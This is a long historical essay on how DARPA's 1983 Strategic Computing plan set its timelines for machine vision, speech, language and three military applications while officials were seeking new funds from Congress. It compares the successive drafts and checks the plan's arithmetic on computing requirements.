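# How funding politics shaped the timelines in DARPA's 1983 Strategic Computing plan

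## The 1983 plan, its authors and the money it sought

Strategic Computing was a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays outside groups to do high-risk research for the military. It ran from 1983 to 1993, cost about $1 billion, and aimed at machine intelligence, meaning computers that see, understand speech and language, reason and plan. DARPA launched it with a ten-year plan, dated 28 October 1983, that set dates for the capabilities the agency expected to reach. The programme produced some useful computers and software, but not machine intelligence. The officials who set the dates were also asking Congress for new funds at the time, so the plan is a well-documented case of a technology forecast whose authors stood to gain if others believed it.

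In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA argued that artificial intelligence (AI), computer design and chip-making had all advanced within a few years, and that a coordinated programme could now combine the results. The agency chose three military demonstrations, which it called applications: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help fly and fight a combat aircraft, and a battle management system for a navy carrier group. All three would need some mix of machine vision, speech recognition, language understanding and expert systems, which are programs that apply many if-then rules taken from human specialists. The applications would build on what DARPA called the technology base, the general-purpose chips, computers and AI software from which many other uses could follow. The plan calls a capability due by a stated fiscal year a "functional objective". These objectives and the plan's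 other dated, checkable goals are its milestones, and they run as far as 1993.

### DARPA and its computing office

The Eisenhower administration created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. It was called ARPA until 1972, when Congress added "Defense" to the name as a reminder of whom the research was for. It stayed small, with 147 staff and a budget of $576 million in 1981, when the whole defence budget was $157.5 billion, according to the main history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). About half the staff were programme managers, who picked the researchers to fund and could often do so in weeks.

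The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), created in 1962, managed DARPA's computing research. IPTO paid for much of the early work on time-sharing, computer graphics and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Most of its money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The researchers it regularly funded became known as the ARPA community, and IPTO usually recruited its managers from this group.

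According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), DARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. In the early years it asked for little in return. One large MIT project spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, a founder of the field, recalled of a DARPA grant, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

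### Heilmeier and the demand for milestones

That arrangement broke down in the 1970s. Senator Mike Mansfield secured a provision in the defence legislation for 1970 that barred the military from funding research with no direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Defense Department kept to the policy. Larry Roberts, who ran IPTO at the time, remembered having to describe AI to Congress in terms of its possible impact instead of its theory.

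George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, went much further. He asked anyone who wanted his approval for a project six questions, including "What are the milestones and the 'mid-term' exams?" He recalled a delegation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He refused, and went through the agency's contract orders looking for concrete deliverables and dates. He cut funding for speech research drastically when it missed its benchmarks. Basic research received about 60 per cent of IPTO's money at the start of the 1970s and 42 per cent in the budget for fiscal year 1980.

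DARPA was already making milestones a condition of funding well before Ronald Reagan took office and before Japan announced its own programme for intelligent computers. The politics of 1983 are therefore not needed to explain why the October plan included dates. It is still an open question why DARPA promised those particular capabilities, and why it promised them so soon. The speech researchers' experience gave the ARPA community a reason for caution, since a group that missed a benchmark could lose its funding, but anyone selling a new programme had an incentive to be less cautious.

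### Four officials

Robert Kahn, an electrical engineer who had helped to design the ARPANET, conceived the programme. He joined DARPA in 1972, but Congress eliminated the project he had come to run. He stayed and worked out the basic protocols of the internet with Vinton Cerf. He had known Heilmeier since graduate school and had no trouble justifying his networking projects to him, so he was used to working to milestones. When DARPA offered him the directorship of IPTO in 1979, he made a larger budget for the office a condition of accepting.

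Kahn had several reasons for wanting more. Nilsson (2009), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, first gives a technical one. Expert systems, speech, vision, networks and computer hardware were all making progress, and Kahn thought a single large programme could integrate them. He was also concerned about Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in October 1981. Roland and Shiman describe the programme as a source of patronage, too, for Kahn's "professional family", the university researchers whom the cuts of the 1970s had left short of money. These motives are hard to separate, because Kahn seems to have sincerely believed that the research was ready, and the people best placed to tell him so were the ones he hoped to fund.

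Robert Cooper, who became DARPA's director in July 1981, made the case for the programme. He had worked at MIT and the Pentagon, directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and worked at a satellite company. He thought too much of DARPA's computing money went to university paper studies, and he wanted results that industry could build and the armed services could use. In the usual shorthand, Kahn favoured technology push, in which general technology comes first and uses follow, while Cooper favoured technology pull, in which a chosen use determines what technology to develop.

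Cooper had agreed to serve for exactly four years, and he did. He spent a year and a half of that term sounding people out about Kahn's idea, and had 21 months left when the October plan appeared. Kahn and Lynn Conway, the programme's first manager, also left in 1985. Most of the milestones therefore fell due after all three had gone, and none of the three would have to explain to a congressional committee why a capability was missing in 1990. The dates still carried a risk, because Kahn's colleagues in the universities would be applying for DARPA contracts when they fell due.

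Conway was a computer scientist from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she had become known for helping to standardise the design of complex chips. She joined DARPA in August 1983, more as an organiser than an originator, and within weeks Cooper had her rewriting Kahn's draft.

Cooper's superior was Richard DeLauer, the Under Secretary of Defense responsible for research. DeLauer, an old friend, had recruited Cooper to DARPA and wanted the agency to serve the new administration's military build-up. He told Cooper early on that Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years.

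### How an agency gets new money

Reagan's defence build-up made it possible to ask for large sums, but Congress could still refuse them. Defence spending rose by 18 per cent between 1981 and 1982, or 9 per cent after inflation, according to John Alic's "Computer technology", a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Alic was correcting their statement that Reagan practically doubled defence spending in his first year. Republicans held the Senate, but the Democratic majority in the House of Representatives was sceptical of the increases, and members of both parties in both chambers were campaigning against waste in the Pentagon. Reagan's first increase passed easily. Each later one met more resistance, until a deficit-reduction law of 1985 stopped the growth and cut funding for Strategic Computing and much else.

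A US agency can spend only money that Congress has provided. Early each year the president sends Congress a budget request for the next fiscal year. Fiscal years begin on 1 October and are named for the year in which they end, so fiscal year 1984 began on 1 October 1983. Congress then normally passes two acts. An authorization act, which for defence comes from the armed services committees, permits a programme and sets a ceiling on its funding. An appropriation act, which comes from a different pair of committees, provides the money. Both acts must pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president. The process repeats every year, so a ten-year research plan needs ten appropriations. That alone gives an agency a reason to schedule visible results for the near future, whatever the pace of the research.

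By April 1983 Cooper was discussing a request for $50 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal year 1984 with the staff of the House Armed Services Committee. Drafts of the plan were circulating by that spring, so the request had some basis, but the first-year sum came before the final text that justified it. That text appeared in October, four weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to cover, and Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December.

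DARPA broke the cost down, in millions of dollars, for the first three years:

| | FY1984 | FY1985 | FY1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base | 26 | 50 | 83 |
| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Programme support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **50** | **95** | **150** |

For fiscal years 1987 and 1988, the table lists only "TBD" (to be determined), with a note that the amounts would depend on progress. The agency still put the five-year cost at about $600 million, which leaves roughly $150 million for each of those two years. It gave no annual figures beyond 1988, although the milestones continue for another five years. The plan's dates of 1990 and 1993 were therefore forecasts that depended on money nobody had yet requested.

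The plan describes the three applications as driving the rest of the program, yet they account for only 12 per cent of the first year's money and 18 per cent of the third's. DARPA explained that the technology had to come first and that spending on applications would climb quickly in the late 1980s. That explanation is reasonable, but this order also meant that most of the money in the early years would go where Kahn wanted it.

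All of this was to be new money. In Washington an "initiative" meant funds added to an existing budget, and Strategic Computing was originally called the Strategic Computing Initiative. Cooper could have moved money out of other computing research instead, but every new project would then have made an enemy of whoever lost a grant. IPTO's entire budget in 1982 was $82 million, and the programme's third year alone would cost nearly twice that. The comparison is rough because several DARPA offices shared the new funds. Alic, reviewing the Roland and Shiman book in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that it does not compare the programme with spending on similar work elsewhere.

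Researchers had little reason to object to these terms. Some outsiders thought the claims were exaggerated but considered that DARPA's problem. At a conference in 1985, one participant said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." But by the summer of 1984 Cooper had dropped "Initiative" from the name, partly because the word prompted Congress to ask what new results it was getting for the new money.

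### The main history and its limits

Much of what is known about the making of the plan comes from Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, and his research associate Philip Shiman. DARPA commissioned their history, and the relationship went badly. Stephen Squires, the DARPA office director who hired them, at first wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and tell the story as they saw it. The historians insisted on using other evidence. Duke wanted the contract to require the historians' best effort, but DARPA, through its contracting agents, wanted it to require a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. A second contract, signed in February 1995, required the buyer's approval before publication.

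Then a new office director, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the history. He reasoned that a favourable one would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. He relented, then changed his mind again and withdrew support. Roland ended the contract early and finished the book without DARPA's money, which probably helped its independence. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed at its central aim, and they suspect that it was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", so the book is hard to read as an official account. A reader might wonder whether the quarrel soured them, and Roland describes it in the preface so that readers can judge.

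Access to records was a more serious problem. DARPA had promised the historians free use of its files but never fully provided it. Officials could not understand why anyone wanted the papers, though the historians saw no sign of a cover-up. The computing office had also lost many of its records in a move between buildings. The best documents came from the garages, attics and basements of former employees, so the available record depends partly on who kept papers and who chose to share them. Conway brought stacks of papers to her interview but would not let the historians look at them, citing an agreement she had signed on leaving the agency.

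The book relies heavily for its account of motives on interviews from 1993 to 1995, a decade or more after the events, when everyone knew how the programme had turned out. Kahn was interviewed on four days and commented on a draft, while Cooper gave one interview, in May 1994. DeLauer is not listed among the interviewees, so his views reach the reader mostly through Cooper. Some of the most quotable evidence about how DARPA sold the programme to Congress is therefore Cooper's recollection of his own clever tactics, which he may have embellished.

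The written record may be unreliable too. When Roland and Shiman showed one document to their history project's advisory board, programme veterans on the board dismissed it as slanted to suit Congress. The historians asked whether any document in the programme could be taken at face value, and nobody could think of one. Roland and Shiman noticed that this answer was convenient for the veterans, because distrust of the papers would give more weight to their own memories. Comparing the surviving drafts of the plan partly gets round the problem. Even if no single version is candid, the drafts show where somebody added a promise or a date that was not in the previous version.

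## How the plan changed across its drafts, 1982 to 1983

DARPA produced at least four versions of the Strategic Computing plan in fourteen months. Kahn wrote the first in September 1982 and a second, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", in the spring of 1983. A revision of the second followed in July, and the plan itself followed in October. Roland and Shiman describe the September and spring drafts in enough detail to compare them with the October plan. The amount of money barely changed across these three versions, but the dates and the reasons for the spending changed.

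| | September 1982 | Spring 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated rival** | Japan | Soviet Union | No country in the executive summary, only "larger forces" |
| **Length** | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | Ten years, 1984 to 1993 |
| **Money** | $648–730 million | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first five years |
| **AI areas** | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| **Applications** | Several possibilities, mostly for a later programme | Pilot's assistant, battle management system and autonomous underwater vehicle, mainly in the second phase | Pilot's associate (air force), carrier battle management system (navy) and autonomous land vehicle (army), from the first year |
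| **Dated goals** | An order for starting the work, with no reported dates for results | Hardware | Hardware, AI functions and applications |

### The first draft

Kahn called his first version "A Defense Program in Supercomputation from Microelectronics to Artificial Intelligence for the 1990's". It was an appendix to IPTO's papers for a review of the president's 1984 budget, so the earliest known draft was already a request for money. Nobody has found a version in which Kahn described the same research without seeking funds for it.

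Kahn proposed to spend $15 million or $30 million in fiscal year 1983 and to reach $225 million a year by 1988, on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. The money would go to microelectronics, supercomputers, "generic applications" and "specific applications". By generic applications Kahn meant AI abilities, such as speech understanding, that programmers could build once and reuse for many purposes. The specific applications were military uses, such as interpreting photographs or assisting a pilot. Kahn expected these to follow naturally once the general software existed, and he thought only one or two "could reach critical mass" within the six years. Roland and Shiman suspect that Kahn called AI an "application" mainly to use Cooper's word for work he already wanted to do.

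Kahn sorted sixteen AI capabilities into three groups by how ready he thought they were. The first group included distributed databases and "natural language front ends", which let a user put requests to a computer in ordinary English. The second included speech understanding and tools for building expert systems, and the third included image understanding and planning aids. Work on the first group would begin at once, on the second a year or so later, and on the third last. Kahn scheduled the start of research, which a funding agency controls, but did not commit to a year in which any of it would work.

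### The spring draft and its hardware dates

Cooper liked the idea but not the draft. After privately sounding out members of Congress and their aides, he told Kahn that they would need a clearer and more forceful proposal to get $600 million or $700 million in new money. Kahn responded with a ten-year programme whose second phase would produce specific military systems. "Survivability" in its title referred to electronics that could withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Kahn proposed making these chips from gallium arsenide instead of silicon.

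Roland and Shiman date this draft to May 1983, but Stanford University's archives hold a version dated 1 April 1983, titled *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability*. It is among the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford AI researcher whom IPTO had long funded, in a folder from a meeting of DARPA contractors in Monterey. Some of the people who hoped to do the research had probably seen the proposal before Congress debated it.

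The first phase would cost $689 million, exactly halfway between the $648 million and the $730 million of the September draft. Perhaps Kahn took the midpoint. Meanwhile, he had cut the AI list from sixteen areas to twelve, added a second phase and assigned $130.5 million to applications. A budget calculated by adding up the cost of each task would normally change when the tasks do. It looks as if the size of the request was settled before its contents, though Kahn could have argued that the underlying research was much the same.

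Kahn also made concessions in the wording, calling the programme "an engineering development program" and offering universities only 25 to 30 per cent of the money, with most of the rest for industry. In fiscal year 1984, DARPA spent the first $49.1 million, and universities received 43 per cent of it. One year is not a fair test of the overall split he promised, because industry's costly development work was still to come. Even so, the first year's spending looks more like the university programme Kahn had in mind than the industrial one he described.

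The spring draft contained a good many dates, nearly all of them for computers and chips:

| Hardware goal | Level in 1983 | First target | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal processing, operations per second | 10–50 million | 1 billion in 1986 | 1 trillion in 1990 |
| Logic machines, inferences per second | 10,000 | 100,000 in 1986 | 100 million in 1990 |
| Multiprocessors, number of processors | A few tens | 100 in 1985 | 1,000 in 1987 |
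| LISP machines, instructions per second | 5 million | 50 million in 1986 | None reported |

Signal processing extracts information from data such as radar returns. Logic machines derive conclusions from facts and rules, and each step is an inference. LISP was the programming language most American AI researchers used.

These targets assumed that progress would speed up. Until 1986, the speed of logic machines would slightly more than double each year, and signal processing speed would grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 4.6 a year, depending on the starting figure. Both would then grow by a factor of about 5.6 a year until 1990. Kahn had a technical reason to expect some acceleration, since he hoped to have machines with 1,000 processors by 1987. But the schedule also placed the fastest growth in the years farthest from the first budget vote.

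Kahn acknowledged the main difficulty with these machines, which was dividing AI work among their processors. In numerical work, such as a weather calculation, a programmer can divide the job beforehand and give each processor a piece. AI programs manipulate symbols, and often nobody knows what the pieces are until the program is running. Kahn wrote that such work needed "dynamic decomposition", meaning that the machine would have to divide the job as it ran. A computer could therefore have the targeted 1,000 processors and still be of limited use for AI.

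Kahn's draft gave performance levels for the AI software but did not commit to delivering any particular capability by a particular date. A speech system would understand any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a very noisy place such as a cockpit. Another program would identify military equipment a mile away with 90 per cent accuracy. Kahn did try to describe, more generally, where each field would stand by the end of the decade.

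### Two diagrams of one programme

Kahn put two diagrams on neighbouring pages of the spring draft. One, which became known as the pyramid, had microelectronics at the bottom, followed by supercomputers, AI and military applications at the top. It illustrated an argument for technology push, that better chips would make faster computers possible, those computers would run AI programs, and the programs would make new military systems possible.

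However, Kahn placed his "major goals" above the applications. These were a new class of "super intelligent computers" and a strong technology base in industry. He treated the applications as a step toward more general technology, which would allow uses that nobody could yet specify.

The second diagram was a time line that ran from "definition" through "experimental development" and "integration and test" to "demonstration" and then "transition", when DARPA would hand the technology to its users. Charles Buffalano, who later became Cooper's deputy, drew it up with Kahn and Craig Fields, another DARPA manager. It resembled a PERT chart, a planning tool from the navy's Polaris missile programme that lays out tasks in order and shows which depend on others.

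Roland and Shiman consider the two diagrams incompatible. They argue that researchers could read the pyramid as open-ended research, while members of Congress could read the time line as a schedule. "Incompatible" may be too strong, since an agency can build general technology and also set a date for a demonstration. The conflict becomes serious when the demonstration needs a component that nobody has invented. If research on machine vision failed, DARPA would build something else under the pyramid's plan, but under the time line the failure would delay the vehicle that depended on it.

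In October DARPA kept both diagrams, the pyramid and the time lines. It added a layer of infrastructure to the bottom of the pyramid, for networks, research computers and chip-making services, and left "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" at the top. The time lines grew much more than the pyramid, and in the appendices each part of the programme had its own, running from 1984 to 1993. DARPA warned that this framework "is not a closed 'PERT' system chart" and called it a "technology envelope" that could accommodate new opportunities. That warning was in the main text's section on programme planning, so someone who looked only at the charts could easily have missed it.

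### The rewrite

Cooper was still dissatisfied after the spring draft. He thought Kahn had explained how DARPA could advance computing but had neglected the military uses of computers. When Kahn went into hospital for elective surgery, Cooper asked Conway to turn the proposal into something he could sell to Congress.

Roland and Shiman date Kahn's hospital stay to September 1983 in their second chapter and to August in their third. September is perhaps more likely, because Conway joined DARPA only in August. The date matters because Kahn supplied the new time lines after he returned, which left him and the researchers he consulted about two months at most before 28 October, and possibly only a few weeks.

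Conway and Kahn also gave different accounts of what Cooper wanted. Conway understood his instruction as "clear and reset", meaning she should keep Kahn's ideas but start again on a blank page. Kahn remembered two visits from his deputy, Duane Adams. Adams first told him that Cooper had asked Conway to "crispen up" the document, and on the second visit said that Cooper thought it was terrible and wanted her to redo it from scratch.

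Conway took a team, mostly from IPTO, to rewrite the plan at the offices of BDM, a contractor in McLean, Virginia. BDM would benefit if Congress accepted the plan, because it was preparing a bid to provide support services for Strategic Computing. It later did that work, but there is no evidence that it influenced any of the plan's goals. The team narrowed the programme, gave the military applications more weight and made the prose livelier.

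Kahn came back to a nearly finished document that he found "punchy" and "inflammatory". It still had no time lines or milestones, and Conway did not have the expertise to write them. Under pressure from Cooper, Kahn agreed to provide them if the report named no author. Roland and Shiman say he was too embarrassed to claim the plan and too jealous to let Conway have the credit. DARPA issued it unsigned, although Conway later listed herself on her website as its "Planning Leader & Editor".

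Kahn got the dates by asking specialists around the country, most of them from the ARPA community, where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. He wanted them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. Their forecasts held only if the money arrived. DARPA then coordinated the forecasts on the time lines. By then Conway's team had already written the case for the three applications, so the specialists were scheduling work toward goals that other people had chosen.

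### From technology push to technology pull

The largest change in the October text was the direction of the argument. Kahn had reasoned from the bottom of the pyramid upwards. Conway's team started with a military task and asked which intelligent functions it required, what sort of computer those functions required, and what chips and infrastructure the computer required. For example, an autonomous vehicle has to see the ground ahead, so it needs machine vision, which needs a very fast computer small enough for the vehicle to carry. DARPA wrote that the applications would "pull" the technology base into existence.

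Each application was meant to drive research on an intelligent function: vision for the vehicle, speech for the pilot's associate, and natural language for the battle management system. All three would also drive research on expert systems. These four functions remained from the sixteen AI areas of 1982, although planning, reasoning and navigation kept a small place in the pyramid.

The cut departed from Kahn's own ranking of what was ready. Of the five areas he had placed in his first group, only natural language survived as a main subject. Distributed databases, message handling, display management and common information services were dropped. Image understanding, which he had placed in the last group, became one of the four main subjects. Kahn may have changed his mind about vision in the intervening year, but a vehicle that found its own way across country would also have made a better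 demonstration than a database.

DARPA's published criteria for choosing the applications were partly technical and partly institutional. An application had to demand "an aggressive but feasible level" of performance from the intelligent functions. It also had to give researchers a stable and visible place to test their work, and the set as a whole had to involve the army, navy and air force. DARPA explained that involving all three would help the technology spread through the armed forces. It also gave each service one project, and therefore a reason to support the budget.

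The rewrite changed how DARPA justified the programme much more than what it intended to buy first. Applications accounted for 19 per cent of first-phase spending in the spring draft, which still left them for later, and 16 per cent of spending in the first three years of the October plan. These periods differ, however, and the applications' share was due to grow.

### The Defense Science Board

Like Congress, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, influenced these choices. After reading Kahn's first draft, DeLauer asked the board to study military uses for the new computers. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg led its task force, which met repeatedly while DARPA was revising the plan. According to the board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), Kahn briefed the group on 13 May. William Perry, a future defence secretary, then suggested autonomous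 weapons, signal interpretation and simulation as areas of application.

In June the members discussed how far ahead they should look. Systems that the services could field within a decade would have to use technology that researchers could already demonstrate. A longer horizon would let the members include ideas that researchers could demonstrate in the 1990s, some of which "might be pushed to a breakthrough if sufficient funding were provided". According to the Defense Science Board minutes, the group chose the longer horizon in consultation with Kahn. A technical panel had thus accepted both the distant date and its dependence on funding four months before the October plan appeared.

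The task force also supplied a reason for interim demonstrations. At Stanford in August, Feigenbaum told the members that applications should be incremental. According to the Defense Science Board minutes, they concluded that DARPA should undertake two or three long-term projects with "incremental demonstrable outputs". The October plan took a similar form. Like DARPA's list of candidates, the group's included autonomous vehicles and a pilot's assistant, but it also included electronic warfare and missile defence.

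These minutes are evidence against the idea that every change was for the benefit of Congress, but they are not independent evidence. Cooper paid for the study from DARPA's budget, and Ronald Ohlander, a DARPA programme manager, was the task force's executive secretary. The members knew about the draft plan, although Lederberg told them their recommendations should stand on their own merit. The August minutes also record plans for a meeting at DARPA on 28 October, the date on the published plan. This may be a coincidence, but the meeting would have been a natural deadline.

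The discussions help to explain the odd change from an underwater vehicle in the spring draft to a land vehicle in the October plan. In July the task force heard about an underwater vehicle that Lincoln Laboratory was already building for DARPA. The members then compared the two environments and, according to the Defense Science Board minutes, agreed that the ground was harder. A land vehicle must constantly avoid trees, rocks and ditches, while an underwater vehicle has fewer obstacles and more time to reason about them. A month earlier, a briefer had estimated that existing computers would move an autonomous vehicle at about one mile an hour. The land vehicle in the October plan was meant to travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

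DARPA replaced the underwater vehicle with a land vehicle, even though the underwater vehicle would have been an easier success. One explanation is that DARPA wanted to balance the services, because the navy already had a project in the carrier battle management system and the army had none. Another explanation is technical. The task force noted that an underwater vehicle senses its surroundings by sound, so it would have done little for research on machine vision. The land vehicle solved both problems, and the surviving papers do not show which mattered more to DARPA.

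### Which goals gained dates

Cooper and Conway were only partly responsible for turning the research proposal into a timetable. In the spring draft, Kahn had already promised a trillion signal-processing operations a second by 1990 and 1,000 processors by 1987. The October plan added dates for the AI functions and for the applications that depended on them.

The hardware dates came first for a sensible technical reason. Engineers could count processors and measure operations per second, and they could extend those numbers from one generation of machines to the next. They had no comparable trend for how well a computer understood a scene or a conversation. As late as 8 July, the revised "Strategic Computing and Survivability" acknowledged that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". In October DARPA said it believed the goals were "achievable under the logic and methods of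 this plan".

Roland and Shiman mention no discovery between July and October that would have made AI easier to schedule. They describe Cooper pressing Kahn for dates after hearing on Capitol Hill that the proposal needed sharpening. Given this sequence, the AI goals probably acquired dates when they did because of the need to sell the programme. The main alternative is that Kahn knew more by the end of October after asking the specialists, although he asked them because Cooper wanted time lines.

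It is harder to say how much of the pressure came from Congress. Cooper had managed projects at NASA and believed in milestones anyway, and the task force had recommended demonstrations for its own reasons. Between the spring and October, the plan also gained a new principal writer, a new argument, a different vehicle and the additional dates, so comparing the drafts cannot isolate the effect of any one change.

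The drafts are least useful for judging whether the AI dates were too early. The spring draft gave no years for those goals, so the drafts can't show whether anyone moved a date earlier to please Congress. A better test would use the estimates the specialists sent to Kahn before DARPA fitted them together, or forecasts the same people had made when no grant depended on the answer.

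## How the October 1983 milestones were calculated and dated

In the October plan, DARPA published the schedule but not the estimates that the specialists had sent to Kahn. It showed some of the arithmetic behind its own estimates of how much computing each application would need, and for machine vision it described the laboratory experiment it had started from. These calculations are clear enough to check, and most are reasonable as rough estimates. But they show only how powerful a computer would have to be, so DARPA had to get the dates in the schedule from somewhere else.

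### The functional objectives

DARPA listed dated objectives for vision, speech and natural language:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Model and recognise simple terrain with crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker, in severe noise and under moderate stress | Some understanding of typed commands, data and queries |
| 1988 | Recognise landmarks and match them with maps in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, adapting to the speaker, in low noise | Understand text on one subject, such as a paragraph of intelligence about an air threat |
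| 1989 | | Connected speech from any speaker, 200 words, in severe noise and under high stress | |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | | Hold a conversation with a user about a planning task |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment | Sentences from any speaker, 10,000 words, natural grammar, in moderate noise | |
| 1993 | | | Help several users to plan, with "substantive understanding" of streams of text |

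The speech goals look out of order because they belong to two different systems. The 1986 and 1989 goals were for the pilot's associate, which would have to work in a fighter cockpit, with noise of up to 115 decibels and a mask distorting the pilot's voice. The 1988 and 1992 goals were for the battle management system, which would be used somewhere quieter and need a much larger vocabulary. Kahn's spring draft had called for 500 words in the noisy setting, with no date attached. When DARPA added a date to the cockpit goal, the figure was 200. Someone may have taken the dates seriously enough to lower the goal, though a single number is weak evidence.

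DARPA was more exact about the years than about the achievements. The speech goals come closest to being testable because they specify vocabulary sizes. However, they include no error rate, and a system that knows 10,000 words would be of little use if it misheard every third one. For language, the agency wanted "some understanding" in 1986 and "substantive understanding" in 1993, without explaining how to tell them apart. It also wanted a text-processing program to find relevant information with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but set no date for this. The vision list lacks the spring draft's target of 90 per cent accuracy in identifying military equipment. DARPA promised detailed evaluation plans and intended to base the performance requirements for each function on the applications.

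The milestone years are also oddly regular. All three functions have goals in 1986 and 1988, and vision continues at two-year intervals until 1992. Independent forecasts for separate fields with different difficulties would be unlikely to match this closely. DARPA stated that it had "interlocked" the time lines so that each function would be ready for the application that needed it. This is normal planning, but it makes the dates hard to read as scientific predictions. Fiscal year 1986 was also the last year for which DARPA gave a budget figure. Perhaps by coincidence, the first results were therefore due just as the agency would be asking for sums it had not yet specified.

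The main text has no such list for expert systems. DARPA instead set an overall target of a system with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second and run at up to five times the speed of real events. Roland and Shiman, who also used the time line in the appendix, date the fivefold speed to 1993. A machine that fast could simulate 100 seconds of a battle in 20 seconds, so a commander could test a plan before ordering it.

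### The applications' time lines

The appendices have a separate chart for each application. The goals in the autonomous land vehicle's chart are the easiest to check because they are speeds. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a 2002 account of research on robotic vehicles, DARPA wanted the vehicle to drive on roads at up to 10 kilometres an hour in 1985 and 80 in 1990. It would avoid obstacles on the road from 1986, starting with fixed, flat-sided objects about 100 metres apart. Off-road driving would begin in 1987 at up to 5 kilometres an hour and reach 10 by 1989.

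These speeds do not fit well with the main text, where DARPA asked readers to imagine a reconnaissance vehicle that could find its own way across 50 kilometres of country, with computers fast enough to guide it at 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA did not specify whether this speed was for roads or open ground. A reader who assumed open ground would have pictured a vehicle six times as fast as the off-road goal for 1989.

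The chart shows how DARPA fitted the dates together. The vision program was due to recognise simple terrain in fiscal year 1986, before the vehicle was due to leave the road in 1987. The 1986 version needed smooth ground with only a few obstacles, but by 1990 the program was supposed to handle rough ground crowded with them.

The other two applications had no measure as simple as speed. DARPA planned to build the pilot's associate in increasingly complex versions and make a decision about the programme at each one. Combat pilots would try these versions in simulators before DARPA moved the system to research aircraft. The battle management system would build on a DARPA and navy project that had already put an expert system aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson.

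Cooper had asked Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, to help define all three applications. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a case study of this work, argues that DARPA set many of its benchmarks, including the speech vocabularies, to suit the applications. That is plausible for speech in a cockpit, a problem few civilian researchers would have chosen. It is less certain for the 10,000-word goal, because Kahn had already proposed that figure in the spring, when he still wanted to leave most work on applications for a second phase.

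### Turning a military task into a computing requirement

DARPA usually worked out an application's requirements by taking laboratory systems that did something similar and estimating how much larger and faster they would have to be for the application.

The vehicle's navigation program, for example, had to plan a route from digital maps, avoid unexpected obstacles, estimate the vehicle's position from landmarks and issue steering commands from moment to moment. DARPA estimated that an expert system for this would need about 6,500 rules and would have to fire 7,000 a second. A rule fires when the program examines it, interprets it in the current situation and responds. Expert systems in 1983 had 2,000 rules on average and fired 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle would therefore need about three times as many rules and have to fire them 70 to 140 times as fast.

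DARPA did not explain the firing rate, but it makes sense for a moving vehicle. At 7,000 rules a second, the program could go through all its rules about once a second, and a vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres in that time. An average system of 1983 would have taken 20 to 40 seconds to go through its 2,000 rules, while the vehicle travelled at least 330 metres. The figure of 6,500 rules is harder to explain because it is strangely exact for a program that nobody had written, even though DARPA qualified it as "on the order of" that number.

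DARPA made similar estimates for the other main functions:

| Function | Size | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle navigation | 6,500 rules | 7,000 rules a second |
| Vehicle vision | | 10–100 billion instructions a second |
| Pilot's associate, monitoring of basic flight systems | Several thousand rules | Perhaps 100 times the existing rate |
| First cockpit speech system | | 40 million instructions a second |
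| Speech from any speaker | 10,000 words | 20 billion instructions a second |
| Battle management expert systems | 20,000 rules | 10 billion instructions a second |
| Natural language | 15,000 words | 1 billion operations a second |

The estimates in rules per second do not closely match those in instructions per second. DARPA noted that firing one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 10,000 instructions per rule, existing systems would have needed up to a million instructions a second, about what a commercial LISP machine provided. But the battle management system was to run 10 billion instructions a second, and the target for expert systems in general was 12,000 rules a second. Together these targets allow more than 800,000 instructions per rule, or about 170,000 if the program ran at five times real speed.

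DARPA expected later rules to be more complex and warned that its rule rates were "for comparison purposes only". The rates are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. They are accurate enough for choosing what sort of computer to develop, but not for setting a schedule, because a tenfold error in the requirement could move a date by years.

The computers also had to fit inside the vehicle. DARPA allowed them 6 to 15 cubic feet of space, no more than 200 to 500 pounds and less than a kilowatt of power. It estimated that this would require cutting size, weight and power by a factor of ten to ten thousand.

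### The vision calculation

DARPA gave the most detail about vision. A "corridor rover" in a university laboratory used a vision program to steer around obstacles. It reanalysed the scene after every metre, and each analysis took 15 minutes of computing.

The rest is multiplication. A vehicle moving at *v* metres a second has 1/*v* seconds for each metre. If the computer takes *T* seconds for each metre, it has to become *T* × *v* times faster. Here *T* is 900 seconds, so the required speed-up is:

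| Vehicle speed | Metres a second | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Walking pace | 1.4 | about 1,300 |
| 10 km/h | 2.8 | 2,500 |
| 60 km/h | 16.7 | 15,000 |
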